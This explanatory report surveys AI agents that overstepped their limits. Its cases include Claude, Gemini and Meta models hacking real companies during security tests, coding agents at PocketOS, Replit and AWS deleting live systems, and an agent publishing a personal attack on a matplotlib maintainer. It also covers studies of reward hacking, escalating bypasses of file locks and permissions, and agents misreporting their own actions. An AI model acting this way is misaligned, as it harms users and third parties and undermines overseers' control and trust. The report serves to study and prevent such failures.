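Meta disclosed a similar case in early August. According to CTV News, the company said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given a Meta model internet access and that the model had exploited a weakness in a third-party service. Unnamed sources cited in Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and said it had changed the victim's internal systems. Meta had not publicly confirmed either detail when the AI Incident Database's *Muse Spark 1.1* entry was written.

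On 18 September Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May during a test by Irregular. As in the Opus 4.7 incident, the fictional target had a real company's name. Sabin reports that the model guessed passwords in one case and used credentials from a public repository in the other two. It stopped once it had identified the companies as real. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, adds that it reportedly took no information. The outcome was much better than in the Opus 4.7 runs, but Anthropic's replays are a reason not to assume that Gemini would stop every time.

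Irregular says that all these disclosures, and OpenAI's disclosures about its own models in Irregular's tests, concern the same underlying issue. It says it told the affected companies in late July. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 7 August the firm declined to say whether the problem had affected any other clients. Google's confirmation came six weeks later, after a report in the *Wall Street Journal*.

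"The same issue" needs some qualification, because Irregular traces the problem to a single evaluation scenario, whereas Anthropic says that each of the three incidents it reported in July involved a different scenario. A shared name explains why Opus 4.7 and Gemini found the wrong company, but it doesn't explain the PyPI package or the scan of 9,000 targets. The common factor in Anthropic's incidents is the unintended internet connection.

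### Operational failure or alignment failure

In July Anthropic described its incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to an alignment failure. The harness is the software that runs a model during a test. In an alignment failure, the model itself behaves in ways its developer did not intend.

There is a good case for this view. Anthropic had given the models false information, and they could get online without breaking out of anything. Security exercises often contain realistic details, so a convincing website is weak evidence that a target is real. The models also kept working on the assigned exercise, and Anthropic found no sign that they were pursuing goals of their own or hiding what they did. Constantin (2026) argues in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that the problem lay mainly with one supplier, and that a model attacking within what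 it understands to be an exercise is doing its assigned task.

Irregular says the name mix-up shows nothing notable about any particular model, because most leading models could easily exploit the real site. That argument concerns only the models' ability, and doesn't explain why Gemini reportedly stopped when it recognised real companies and Opus 4.7 did not.

Opus 4.7 carried on in all four runs, even though it had already written that its target was real. The prompt's false claim that the model was offline can't explain this either, though it might well lead a model to mistake a real server for a simulated one.

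By September Anthropic had changed its mind and attributed the models' behaviour to two forms of misalignment. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other was recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic also said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. When it tried to check the models' internal states, it found only weak evidence that Mythos 5 had doubts it did not write down.

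Anthropic also found that its own training choices may have contributed to the biased reasoning, though it found no single cause. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them partly on tasks that reward a model for accepting that it is blocked. It released the other version, which employees found much more usable, and now considers it a mistake to have left those tasks out. i24NEWS's *Google says Gemini accessed external companies’ systems during cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes Google security executive Heather Adkins on the importance of training powerful models "to behave responsibly".

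The September view is more convincing, but the operational failure still matters. If the connection had been closed, none of these companies would have suffered an intrusion. Once it was open, the amount of damage depended on how the models behaved, which varied a good deal. The version of Opus 4.6 that kept trying to quit is the easiest to excuse, and Mythos 5 is the hardest because it identified the harm in advance and then found reasons to go ahead.

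Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic itself, which has not named the victims. It has published the Mythos 5 transcript and signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation.

Mythos 5 also misbehaved in a test where the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately given agents internet access, to mirror the tools a real attacker would have. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the agents took sustained action against real people that went beyond their task. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) identifies the model as Mythos 5.

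Such incidents continued after Irregular fixed its set-up. In October, agents in an evaluation involving another firm, Trajectory Labs, probed the website of the research organisation Epoch AI and impersonated its staff, according to Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*. The agents did not get any private data.

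## Coding agents that delete or damage hosted systems

Coding agents have destroyed live data during routine commercial jobs, such as fixing an error or building a web page. This usually happened while they were trying to fix a problem that was blocking them. Unlike the agents in the security tests, they had not been told to attack anything.

### The PocketOS deletion

The fullest account of the PocketOS case is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which the company's founder, Jer Crane, posted on X on 25 April 2026, the day after the deletion. PocketOS was using Cursor, a coding tool, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as the model, and kept its data with Railway, a cloud hosting company.

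The agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, where developers try out changes before customers get them. It ran into a credential mismatch, which Crane doesn't explain further, and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, the cloud equivalent of a hard disk. It needed a Railway token to do that and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. Crane says he didn't know it could also delete volumes.

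The agent deleted the volume by sending a single command to Railway's API, the interface programs use to give Railway instructions. Railway carried out the command without asking for confirmation, and the deletion took nine seconds. The volume held the live database of PocketOS's customers and its backups. The newest copy Crane could find was three months old.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment and had not checked whether the live system used the same volume. Many headlines called this a confession. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* is more cautious and notes that AI systems generate such text from patterns and tend to please the user. The reply is weaker evidence than the notes OpenAI's agents wrote before they acted, because this agent wrote it afterwards, in answer to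 an upset customer.

Even so, the explanation is plausible. If it is right, the agent was mistaken about what it was deleting, but the deletion was still outside its task because nobody had asked it to delete a staging volume either.

The agent also wrote that it had broken a rule against running "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them. Git tracks versions of code, so the rule as quoted did not literally cover a cloud disk. Users would expect an agent to apply the same caution there, but a written rule can easily fail to cover the command that causes the damage.

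### What PocketOS lost and recovered

On the Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars and the rental firms had no record of them. Crane restored the three-month-old copy, which got the firms working again, but with large gaps in their data. He spent the day helping them rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Firms that had signed up in the past three months were missing from the database, although the payment company Stripe was still billing them. Crane also contacted lawyers.

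Crane wrote all this before he knew that the data had survived. On Sunday he announced that Railway had recovered it. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reports that both Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said the data was restored 30 minutes after the two got in touch. They seem to have counted from a later exchange than their first, since Crane's Saturday post already quotes a reply from Cooper. PocketOS was without its current records for roughly two days.

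In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says the customer got all its data back. Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site, but the agent's command had made the backups look unavailable on screen. The lasting loss was therefore a weekend of disruption and manual work, much less than Crane had feared. Neither he nor Railway has given a figure for this loss, and neither mentions any payment to the rental firms. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) found no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

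Railway and Crane disagree about whether the token's access could have been limited. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited and that each one gave full control. Abdelwahab replied that customers could already limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, but that PocketOS's token covered the whole account. He conceded that Railway didn't make the choice obvious. Crane is still partly right, because PocketOS only wanted the token for changing domains, and none of the ordinary tokens on Abdelwahab's list is limited to one kind of operation.

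Railway's statements also differ on how the agent got the token. Cooper told ABC News that the customer's AI had been "granted" a token with full permissions, while Abdelwahab says the agent found it on the user's machine, which matches Crane's account. The difference affects how much blame falls on PocketOS, which had left a powerful token where an agent could read it but had not given it to the agent for this job.

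Cooper first told Crane that such a deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible", but this was how the API normally worked. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's help forum, a customer reported deleting the wrong volume on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion. A Railway employee replied, citing the company's documentation, that the API deleted volumes immediately and permanently. Volumes deleted through Railway's website could be restored for 48 hours. Railway extended this 48-hour period to the API within days of the PocketOS case, and its *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) gives the case as the reason.

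The forum thread suggests that such a loss could happen without an AI agent, and it shows that Railway had recent warning of the danger.

### The Replit agent and the code freeze

In July 2025 an agent deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, a software investor whose company is SaaStr. The agent belonged to Replit, a platform where people build software by describing what they want. According to a Fast Company article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, Lemkin had spent nine days using the agent to build a front end, the part of an app that users see, for a database of business contacts. He had then told it to freeze the code.

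The agent also had written instructions to make no more changes without explicit permission, according to Analytics India Magazine. It ran a database command anyway and deleted the contacts. In screenshots Lemkin posted, the agent said it had "panicked" when it saw an empty database and had assumed the command would be safe. That explanation has the same weakness as the one Crane got. The breach is clearer than at PocketOS because Lemkin had expressly told the agent to stop.

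Lemkin had built the app entirely on Replit and kept its database there, and the agent doing development work could change the live data without having to search for a token. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called this "unacceptable" and said it should never be possible. SFist (2025) reports that he offered Lemkin a refund and promised to separate development databases from live ones.

The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back to an earlier state. Lemkin believed for a while that he had lost everything, and he repeated the agent's claim in public as fact. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data himself. Masad said Replit had backups, according to California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*, and The Stack (2025) found that Replit's documentation already described rollback as covering database changes.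 SaaStr concluded that a company should check its backups independently of what an AI system says about them.

### Amazon's dispute over Kiro

Unlike Replit, Amazon did not accept that its coding agent was at fault when the *Financial Times* reported in February 2026 that the agent, Kiro, had caused an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the newspaper's four sources said that engineers let Kiro make certain changes in mid-December 2025, and that it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". This interrupted a customer-facing system for 13 hours.

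An AWS spokesperson confirmed an outage to Reuters, but the company disputed its cause and importance. In a public rebuttal, Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls". It said the outage affected only Cost Explorer, a tool that shows customers what they spend on AWS, in one of AWS's 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted it about the problem. It added that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action.

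The two accounts overlap more than Amazon's tone suggests. An overly broad role explains how Kiro was able to delete the environment, but Amazon's rebuttal does not address why it did. The company elsewhere conceded that AI was involved when it called it "a coincidence that AI tools were involved". It also said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts. The *Financial Times* reported that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers using them, and that the engineers had not needed a colleague's approval. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

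Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have caused the same outage. But nobody has reported what problem Kiro was trying to solve, so we cannot tell whether a competent engineer would have considered deleting the environment.

The newspaper also described a second outage, involving another Amazon coding tool. Amazon called the claim that it had affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. The denial is therefore about which part of the company was affected, and does not settle what the tool did.

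### An attack on a volunteer's reputation

In February 2026 an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun offered a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of its volunteer maintainers, declined it. The project requires a human to be involved in new code, and the maintainers had set this task aside for beginners.

The agent's log, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), lists the refusal under "Obstacle encountered". The agent then searched Shambaugh's past contributions for signs of hypocrisy, wrote a blog post accusing him of gatekeeping and ego, and linked to the post from the rejected submission. In the log, the agent called this a "counterattack" and listed "Research is weaponizable" among its lessons.

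The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that lets people run agents on their own computers. The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and described the project as a social experiment. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh quotes the operator's account of telling the agent to fix bugs in scientific software and blog often about its work. When the agent reported comments from maintainers, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the post or reading it before publication.

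The agent also had a personality file, which included the description "scientific programming God" and instructions not to back down when it was right, but also not to be "an asshole". The agent could edit the file, and the operator did not know when some of the more combative lines had appeared.

How far the agent acted alone is uncertain. Willison (2026) thought an OpenClaw agent might well do this unprompted, but noted how easily a person could have told it to. Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent wrote the post without direction, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that a human was only pretending to be an agent. His best evidence is that the post appeared eight hours into 59 hours of continuous activity by the account. This shows that an agent was running, but the operator could still have sent it a short message. The operator's denial is weak evidence by itself,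 because the operator is anonymous and has a reason to play down their part.

The agent later published an apology but left the attack online. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had followed a link straight to its post. He spent hours that day writing a reply. The dispute was also pointless, because the maintainers later decided the speed improvement was too fragile to adopt.

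The agent used its own accounts, so it needed no stolen password, and publishing blog posts was part of its job. Under the four limits set out earlier, it had the technical access it needed and arguably stayed within the wording of the request. It is unclear whether the operator would have accepted the post beforehand. Shambaugh objects to what the post said, which he calls defamatory.

### From obstacle to irreversible action

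The cases follow a similar sequence. An agent meets an obstacle, chooses its own remedy, has enough access to carry it out, and does something the user can't easily undo.

| Case | Instruction | Obstacle | Access | Action | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Routine work in staging | Credential mismatch | Token found in an unrelated file | Deleted a volume | About two days without current records |
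| Replit, July 2025 | Build a front end, then freeze the code | Database that looked empty | Built-in access to live data | Ran a database command | Contacts erased, later recovered |
| AWS, December 2025 | Make certain changes | Not reported | An engineer's overly broad role | Reportedly deleted and recreated an environment | One cost tool down in one region, reportedly for 13 hours |
| matplotlib, February 2026 | Fix bugs and blog about it | Rejected code | The agent's own accounts | Published a personal attack | A volunteer's reputation and time |

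The agents' fixes in the three hosting cases are less strange than they look, because rebuilding an environment from scratch is a normal repair when nobody depends on it. Abdelwahab suggests that an agent may misunderstand the difference between staging and production, the live system, and so may not recognize that a business relies on the disk it is about to delete. This explanation fits the PocketOS case well but the Replit case less well, because a code freeze rules out changes whether or not they seem safe.

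Only the PocketOS agent is known to have searched for a credential. Lemkin's agent already had access to the live data, and Kiro reportedly had an engineer's permissions. Excess authority was more common in these cases than the use of a found credential. The usual remedies, such as tokens with narrower permissions and a delay before deletion, work regardless of why the agent acted.

An agent may also delete data when its task requires no changes. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, another thread on Railway's forum, a user says he asked Railway's built-in agent to analyse a connection error and it deleted the disk holding backups of a live database. Railway did not reply in the thread, and nobody else has confirmed the story. His account conflicts with Abdelwahab's statement that Railway's agent holds all destructive operations for the user's review.

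Neither deletion was irreversible, since PocketOS and Lemkin both got their data back, though not the time they lost. Both had first been misinformed that the data was gone: Railway's screen showed this to PocketOS, and the agent told Lemkin. The attack on Shambaugh was harder to reverse than either deletion, because restoring a backup can't undo its effect on the opinions of people who have already read it.

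### Who bore the harm

Lemkin was the Replit agent's user, and the reported loss was his own. In the AWS case, Amazon had built and deployed the agent and given it the task, so most of the harm fell on the company responsible. The customers who could not see their spending were third parties, though Amazon's statement suggests that few of them noticed.

PocketOS was the agent's user and lost a weekend to repairs, but much of the disruption fell on its customers, the car rental firms. They had not chosen Cursor, Claude or Railway, and Crane writes that they "had no idea any of it was possible". The people waiting for their cars were customers of the rental firms rather than of PocketOS. Both groups are third parties, but only the rental firms can complain to PocketOS as their supplier.

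Shambaugh had no such relationship with anyone involved. The operator remained anonymous and kept the agent running for six days after the post. The operator had also switched between models from several companies, so no single developer could see everything the agent was doing. Shambaugh has called for rules that would make agents traceable to the people who run them and hold those people liable.

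## Why agents overstep, and how often

In most cases so far, an agent ran into an obstacle and found its own way past it. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI reviewed records of its tests and of the models' training to find out why. It names four patterns: cheating for a better score, persistence on tasks that look impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents taking on one another's goals. OpenAI could count some of this behaviour in the records, but its account of what caused the behaviour is mostly inference.

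### What training rewards

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. The score usually depends on the result, such as whether a set of tests passes. If the model got a good result by accessing something it shouldn't have, training makes that action more likely too, along with the useful ones.

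OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* gives two examples. One agent had to recreate a piece of software that it could test only by sending inputs and looking at the outputs. It found a flaw that gave it access to the original, copied the original into its answer and earned a high reward. Another agent had to publish a post with a particular "updated" time on a practice social media site, but the site offered no way to set the time. The agent discovered that its browser ran with administrator rights, used them to take control of the machine and changed the time, which also earned a reward. The PocketOS deletion followed much the same pattern.

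OpenAI used AI monitors to search the agents' written reasoning for this kind of probing, and found that it became more common over part of a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack. This measurement depends on monitors that OpenAI had tuned with hindsight. OpenAI infers that the rewarded probing "may have contributed" to what the model did in July. It is right to be cautious, because a rising trend doesn't show that the rewards caused the later attack. A better test would be to train the model again without those episodes and see whether the behaviour disappears. METR has said that such experiments would help, according to The Decoder.

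Deciding what to stop rewarding is also hard. Most of the cheating OpenAI found was simple, such as looking up an answer on a public website or in a project's version history (the record of its past changes), and users often want an agent to find shortcuts like these.

Models from companies other than OpenAI also do this. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave models from several companies, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3, 20 difficult programming tasks taken from three large open-source projects. Each model tried each task three times. Gui had cut off the network and removed every later version of the code, so there was no finished answer to find. Nearly every model searched for one anyway. The models typically began by trying to solve the task themselves, and when they got stuck, they searched the project's history, then the raw storage underneath it, and finally the whole disk.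 They rarely did this on easier problems.

Gui calls the behaviour a "learned shortcut" that models pick up in training environments where the answer leaks. This fits OpenAI's findings, but Gui did not observe any training. A capable model might instead work out for itself that an answer could be on the disk. Gui's most serious category also includes listing the libraries installed on the machine, which an engineer might do for ordinary reasons.

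### Tasks with no way to finish

OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22%, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one of the other 700 (93/198 compared with 7/700).

Fortune reports that the experts who built ExploitGym suspected that a few of its tasks were impossible, though an unsolved task may still be solvable. Wijk and colleagues explain that impossible tasks could be included by accident because it is not always easy to tell whether an attacker can exploit the weakness that a task specifies. An agent given an impossible task could follow its instructions perfectly and never get the flag. The scoring did not reward it for reporting that the task was broken, so it could pass only by cheating.

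The 93% figure doesn't prove that this is what drove the agents. Agents with solvable tasks may have finished before they came across the message board, in which case the unsolved tasks mattered mainly because they kept agents running. Anthropic's replays are better evidence of cause because the only change was permission to quit without penalty. Its research model always quit when given that permission, but the replays covered only one model in one situation.

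### Longer runs

OpenAI varied how much its agents could reason, in some cases allowing far more than its products do. Agents that could reason for longer were more likely to join the message board. OpenAI concludes that persistence makes bad behaviour worse, because agents that keep failing turn to methods further outside what they are allowed to do.

A longer run is riskier even if the agent's chance of overstepping at each action stays the same. Suppose that chance is 1 in 10,000. Over *n* actions, the chance of overstepping at least once is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ. That is about 1% for 100 actions and about 16% for 1,800, roughly the number Claude Opus 4.7 had taken when it found a real company. OpenAI's figures on the message board can't show whether the risk accumulated in this way or escalated, with each failure leading to a riskier attempt.

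Records of individual runs do show escalation. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, describe a run in which GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, tried to edit a read-only file. When the edit failed, the model tried to change the file's permissions. When that also failed, it found a second lock on the file, removed it and made the edit. It described each step as a routine repair, so a user skimming the log would have seen a file being fixed, and it never mentioned removing the lock again. In another run, Kimi K3 tried six ways to get around a lock.

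*Permission Denied* (2026) measured how often coding agents hit restrictions in a locked-down environment. Agents hit at least one block in 14.4% of attempts at tasks that the restrictions did not affect, and in 67.8% of attempts at tasks that the restrictions blocked by design. Some of that increase is unavoidable, because an agent can hardly work on a blocked task without hitting the block. A more informative figure is that agents hit the network restriction 10.5 times on average in attempts where they hit it at all. Many of those requests may have been innocent attempts to download something. The paper treats its figures as associations, not causes.

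### Goals from other agents

On the message board, agents also took assignments from one another. One agent acted as a coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments, about 10% of the total while it was active. Wijk and colleagues checked the records of 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine of the agents had received work traceable to this coordinator. Because the sample is small, the true share of agents could be anywhere from about 15% to 50%.

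OpenAI searched its training records and found rare cases of agents without its official collaboration tool improvising their own channel. In the training run it examined, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly level, but more serious kinds, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI believes that the models learned to cooperate where it was useful and carried the habit over to tasks they were supposed to do alone. This is plausible, but again OpenAI has no experiment connecting the explanation to the trend.

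Most agents did not take part. Wijk and colleagues write that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, so the roughly 1,200 on the board were at most about 6% of them. An agent can also overstep when acting alone, as the deletions at PocketOS and Replit show.

OpenAI describes the attack as an outlier that required a combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. The message board was unusual, but impossible tasks and persistent models are much more common. OpenAI itself says that at the scale of its training, it is difficult to make sure every problem can be solved in the intended way.

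### The same model in different surroundings

After the attack, OpenAI tested how often a model breaks into systems outside its task while working on ExploitGym. One set-up used the short, generic system prompt (the standing instructions that come before any task) that OpenAI gives research models. The other used the system prompt and surrounding software from its products. With the production set-up, the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold. In its technical report, OpenAI attributes this result to ChatGPT's set-up in one place and to that of Codex, its coding agent, in another, where it also calls the experiments preliminary.

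The result shows that a bare test is a poor guide to how often a model would overstep for a customer. It doesn't show that the model has lost its tendency to overstep, because Codex's system prompt encourages it to stay within bounds, and the bare test shows how it behaves without that prompt. OpenAI changed the prompt and the software together, so it is unclear which made the difference.

"Could fall" is a weaker claim than "fell", and OpenAI gives no baseline, so readers can't tell how many break-ins would remain. If a model broke into outside systems in 5% of runs, a 100-fold reduction would still leave ten break-ins in 20,000 runs.

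Independent tests also find that the software a model runs in has a large effect on how often it oversteps. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents given 500 harmless jobs did anything the user had not authorised. In one job, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains some rubbish and the only backup of a set of live passwords. The researchers ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 in several agent products. It overstepped in 1.1% of runs in OpenHands, which tends to ask before it continues, and in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code with its permission checks off. Despite its caution, OpenHands also completed slightly more of its tasks on average.

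Even the ranking of models depended on the product. Of the three models that Qu and colleagues ran in every product, Sonnet 4.6 overstepped most often in Claude Code and least often in the command-line version of Codex. A model's rate of overstepping therefore means little unless the reader knows which software the model ran in.

The wording of the request had a less certain effect. In a pilot with 76 jobs, another model, GLM-4.6, never overstepped in Claude Code when the prompt spelled out what it was allowed to touch. Without that passage, it overstepped in 17.1% of runs. In the full set of 500 jobs, which varied much more, the difference between the two prompts shrank to 2.6 percentage points for the same model.

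### A rate from Anthropic's review

Anthropic's July review covered 141,006 runs. In six of them, a Claude model broke into a real organisation's systems, a rate of about 4.3 per 100,000.

This figure counts the six runs as separate events, but four of them hit the same company for the same reason. Counting those four as one incident makes more sense and gives three incidents, a rate of about 2.1 per 100,000.

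The estimate is rough because it is based on only three incidents. If incidents happen independently and at a constant average rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the 95% confidence interval for the expected count is 0.62 to 8.77. Dividing by 141,006 gives roughly 0.4 to 6.2 incidents per 100,000. The calculation leaves out the January incident, which Anthropic found only after this review.

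Neither rate is a good estimate for everyday use, and in some ways both are too high. Anthropic's tests called for attacks and ran without the usual safeguards, unlike most customers' work.

In other ways these figures are too low. They count only break-ins at outside organisations, so they would miss an agent that wiped its own user's database. The 141,006 runs also include every run that could have reached the internet, and in most of those the model may never have found a tempting real target. Once a model did find one, the danger was far greater, as the replays of the Opus 4.7 run showed. An ordinary coding agent may encounter live systems every day. Nobody has published the figures needed to adjust the rate for these differences, and it isn't clear whether the adjusted rate would be higher or lower.

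### What controlled tests find

Researchers can avoid part of this problem by putting every agent in the same situation and counting how often it oversteps. Two groups of tests from 2026 do this, in addition to those by Qu and colleagues and by Lim and Neo. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) has 30 security tasks that an agent can complete only by breaking the limits in its instructions. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) uses small coding jobs built around four boundaries. In one, a service refuses a request, but there is an older route beside it marked "do not use".

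| Study | Situation | Models or products | How often agents overstepped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qu and colleagues | Harmless jobs, such as tidying a folder | Three models in each of four agent products | 0.2% to 27.7% of runs |
| Caldwell and colleagues | Security tasks with no permitted solution | Eight models, including Claude Opus 4.8 | 13% to 66% of runs |
| Lim and Neo | A colleague's credential lies in a nearby file | GPT-5.6 Terra, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1 to 6 of 100 runs |
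| Lim and Neo | The file to be edited is read-only | The same three | 87 to 94 of 100 runs |
| Lim and Neo | The user only asks questions | The same three | 6 to 31 of 100 runs |
| Dhuri | A boundary in a small coding job | Three agent products, one of them running GPT-6.1 Sol | 5 of 90 steps with a filter blocking forbidden requests; 4 of 60 runs without one |

How often agents overstep varies widely, and much of the variation comes from the situation. Lim and Neo cut off 100 real coding sessions partway and had another AI model play the user and supply the results of the agent's commands. The same three models almost never used a colleague's credential but nearly always got around a file's read-only setting.

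The read-only result looks worse than it is, because an agent could reasonably mistake the error for a fault that needs fixing. Lim and Neo repeated the test with a written rule against editing such files or changing their permissions. With the rule in place, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro never bypassed the lock, but Kimi K3 still did in 13 of 100 runs. In one of these, it called the rule a "hard constraint" and then looked for ways around it. Misunderstanding can explain most of the original result, but not those 13 runs. The difference between the models also shows that the choice of model matters, since all three ran in the same environment.

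The low figure for the colleague's credential is probably an underestimate, because in some runs the agent never issued a command that would have revealed it. By contrast, Dhuri found that OpenCode, a coding agent running a DeepSeek model, used an access token in all five runs where a usable one was in the project's files and no rules file was present. Five runs is a very small sample, but the result makes the 1% to 6% range less reassuring.

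The rates in *ScopeBench* are the highest outside the read-only test because its tasks can't be completed without breaking the rules. In one, the agent has an ordinary account at a help desk and must find out whether it can read a restricted ticket. It can, but only by reassigning the ticket to itself, which its instructions forbid. An agent that follows its instructions has to stop and report failure. Caldwell and colleagues therefore treat the results as an upper bound for work where a permitted route exists. An AI judge identified many of the violations and was somewhat too strict. A human expert agreed with 36 of the 50 it flagged in a sample. Corrected for this, the violation rates range from about 4% to 62%.

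More capable models were not consistently better or worse at staying within limits. Opus 4.8 solved more tasks than Sonnet 4.6 when there were no limits (81% against 71%), but broke limits less often when they were set (30% of runs against 66%). One of the two weakest models broke them least often, but it could solve only 12% of the tasks, so its low rate may be partly due to a lack of skill.

In 46 runs, the agent crossed the boundary and obtained the secret text but never submitted it. Caldwell and colleagues found that models sometimes identified their actions as out of scope at this point and looked for a permitted solution instead. That is better than carrying on, but the agent has already intruded on the owner's system.

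Dhuri's tests, from October 2026, are the most recent and the smallest. They suggest that overstepping is fairly rare in small coding jobs. One researcher ran each case once, with the products' permission prompts switched off. One of the four boundaries was an instruction planted for the agent to find, so that one tested hijacking more than overeagerness.

### Records from real use

None of these tests can measure how often agents overstep in real work. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) come closer in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*. They searched 20,574 real coding sessions from 1,639 software projects for moments when the developer objected to what the agent had done. Such episodes became less common over time, but breaches of the developer's constraints made up a growing share of them. From these trends alone, we can't tell whether the breaches became more or less frequent.

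The method also misses some harm to third parties because it records a problem only when the developer complains. It doesn't count damage an agent does to someone else's system if the developer never finds out or doesn't mind.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects individual cases, 44 so far, in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions. METR began the collection for a risk assessment in early 2026 that involved Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR scores each case for deception and for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope. An honest mistake about which database is live would therefore not count as overreach.

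Of the 44 cases, 18 come from METR's own tests, 24 from public documents and two from companies that shared them anonymously. METR chose its 18 as the most interesting of more than 100 successful instances of cheating that a quick review had turned up. Of the 24 public cases, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes about its models, and the other three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic may simply have described more of its cases in enough detail to be included, so these counts don't show that Claude misbehaves more often than OpenAI's models.

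Like any collection of cases that doesn't count the runs in which nothing went wrong, this one can't give a rate, a trend or a fair comparison between companies. It can show that a kind of behaviour occurs and what forms it takes. In 25 of the cases, for example, the agent both overreached and was deceptive in some way, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look.

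METR also reports that no agent in the collection effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. But the collection includes only cases that somebody noticed and passed on, so an agent that had erased its traces well would probably be missing. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not report or did not catch.

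## Limiting what an agent can reach and change

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder wrote that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This basic rule, called the principle of least privilege, was meant mainly to limit the damage from accidents and errors.

Organisations rarely follow the principle of least privilege. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a security vendor's analysis in which cloud accounts used only 1% of their permissions. It also cites a study in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on the code-hosting site GitHub had more permissions than they needed.

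### Measuring excess authority

An agent's excess authority is the set of actions that its credentials allow but its task does not require.

Suppose a developer has a cloud token that lets her read settings, change web domains, restart servers and delete disks in each of three environments (test, staging and live), so *C* contains 12 actions. She asks an agent to point the live website's domain at a new address. The agent needs to read the live settings and change the live domains, so *T* contains two actions and *E* contains ten. The table compares her token with three narrower ones.

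| Token | Actions allowed | Excess actions | Can it delete the live disk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own | 12 | 10 | Yes |
| Live environment only, all four kinds of action | 4 | 2 | Yes |
| All environments, but only reading settings and changing domains | 6 | 4 | No |
| Live environment only, reading settings and changing domains | 2 | 0 | No |

The number of excess actions a token allows is a poor measure of its danger. The token limited to the live environment allows fewer excess actions than the one limited by kind of action, but it can still destroy the company's data. Railway let customers limit tokens like PocketOS's by environment but not by kind of operation. If PocketOS's token had to change the live site's domains, limiting it to the live environment would not have protected the live database.

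The developer needs the full token because over a year she will change domains, restart servers and delete old disks, but most of its permissions are unnecessary for any single task. This rarely causes trouble while she holds the token, since people don't use most of the authority they have. An agent that hits an error may well try the permissions she never uses. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios where a less powerful tool would have been enough. Six of the agents chose a more powerful one in over 30% of cases.

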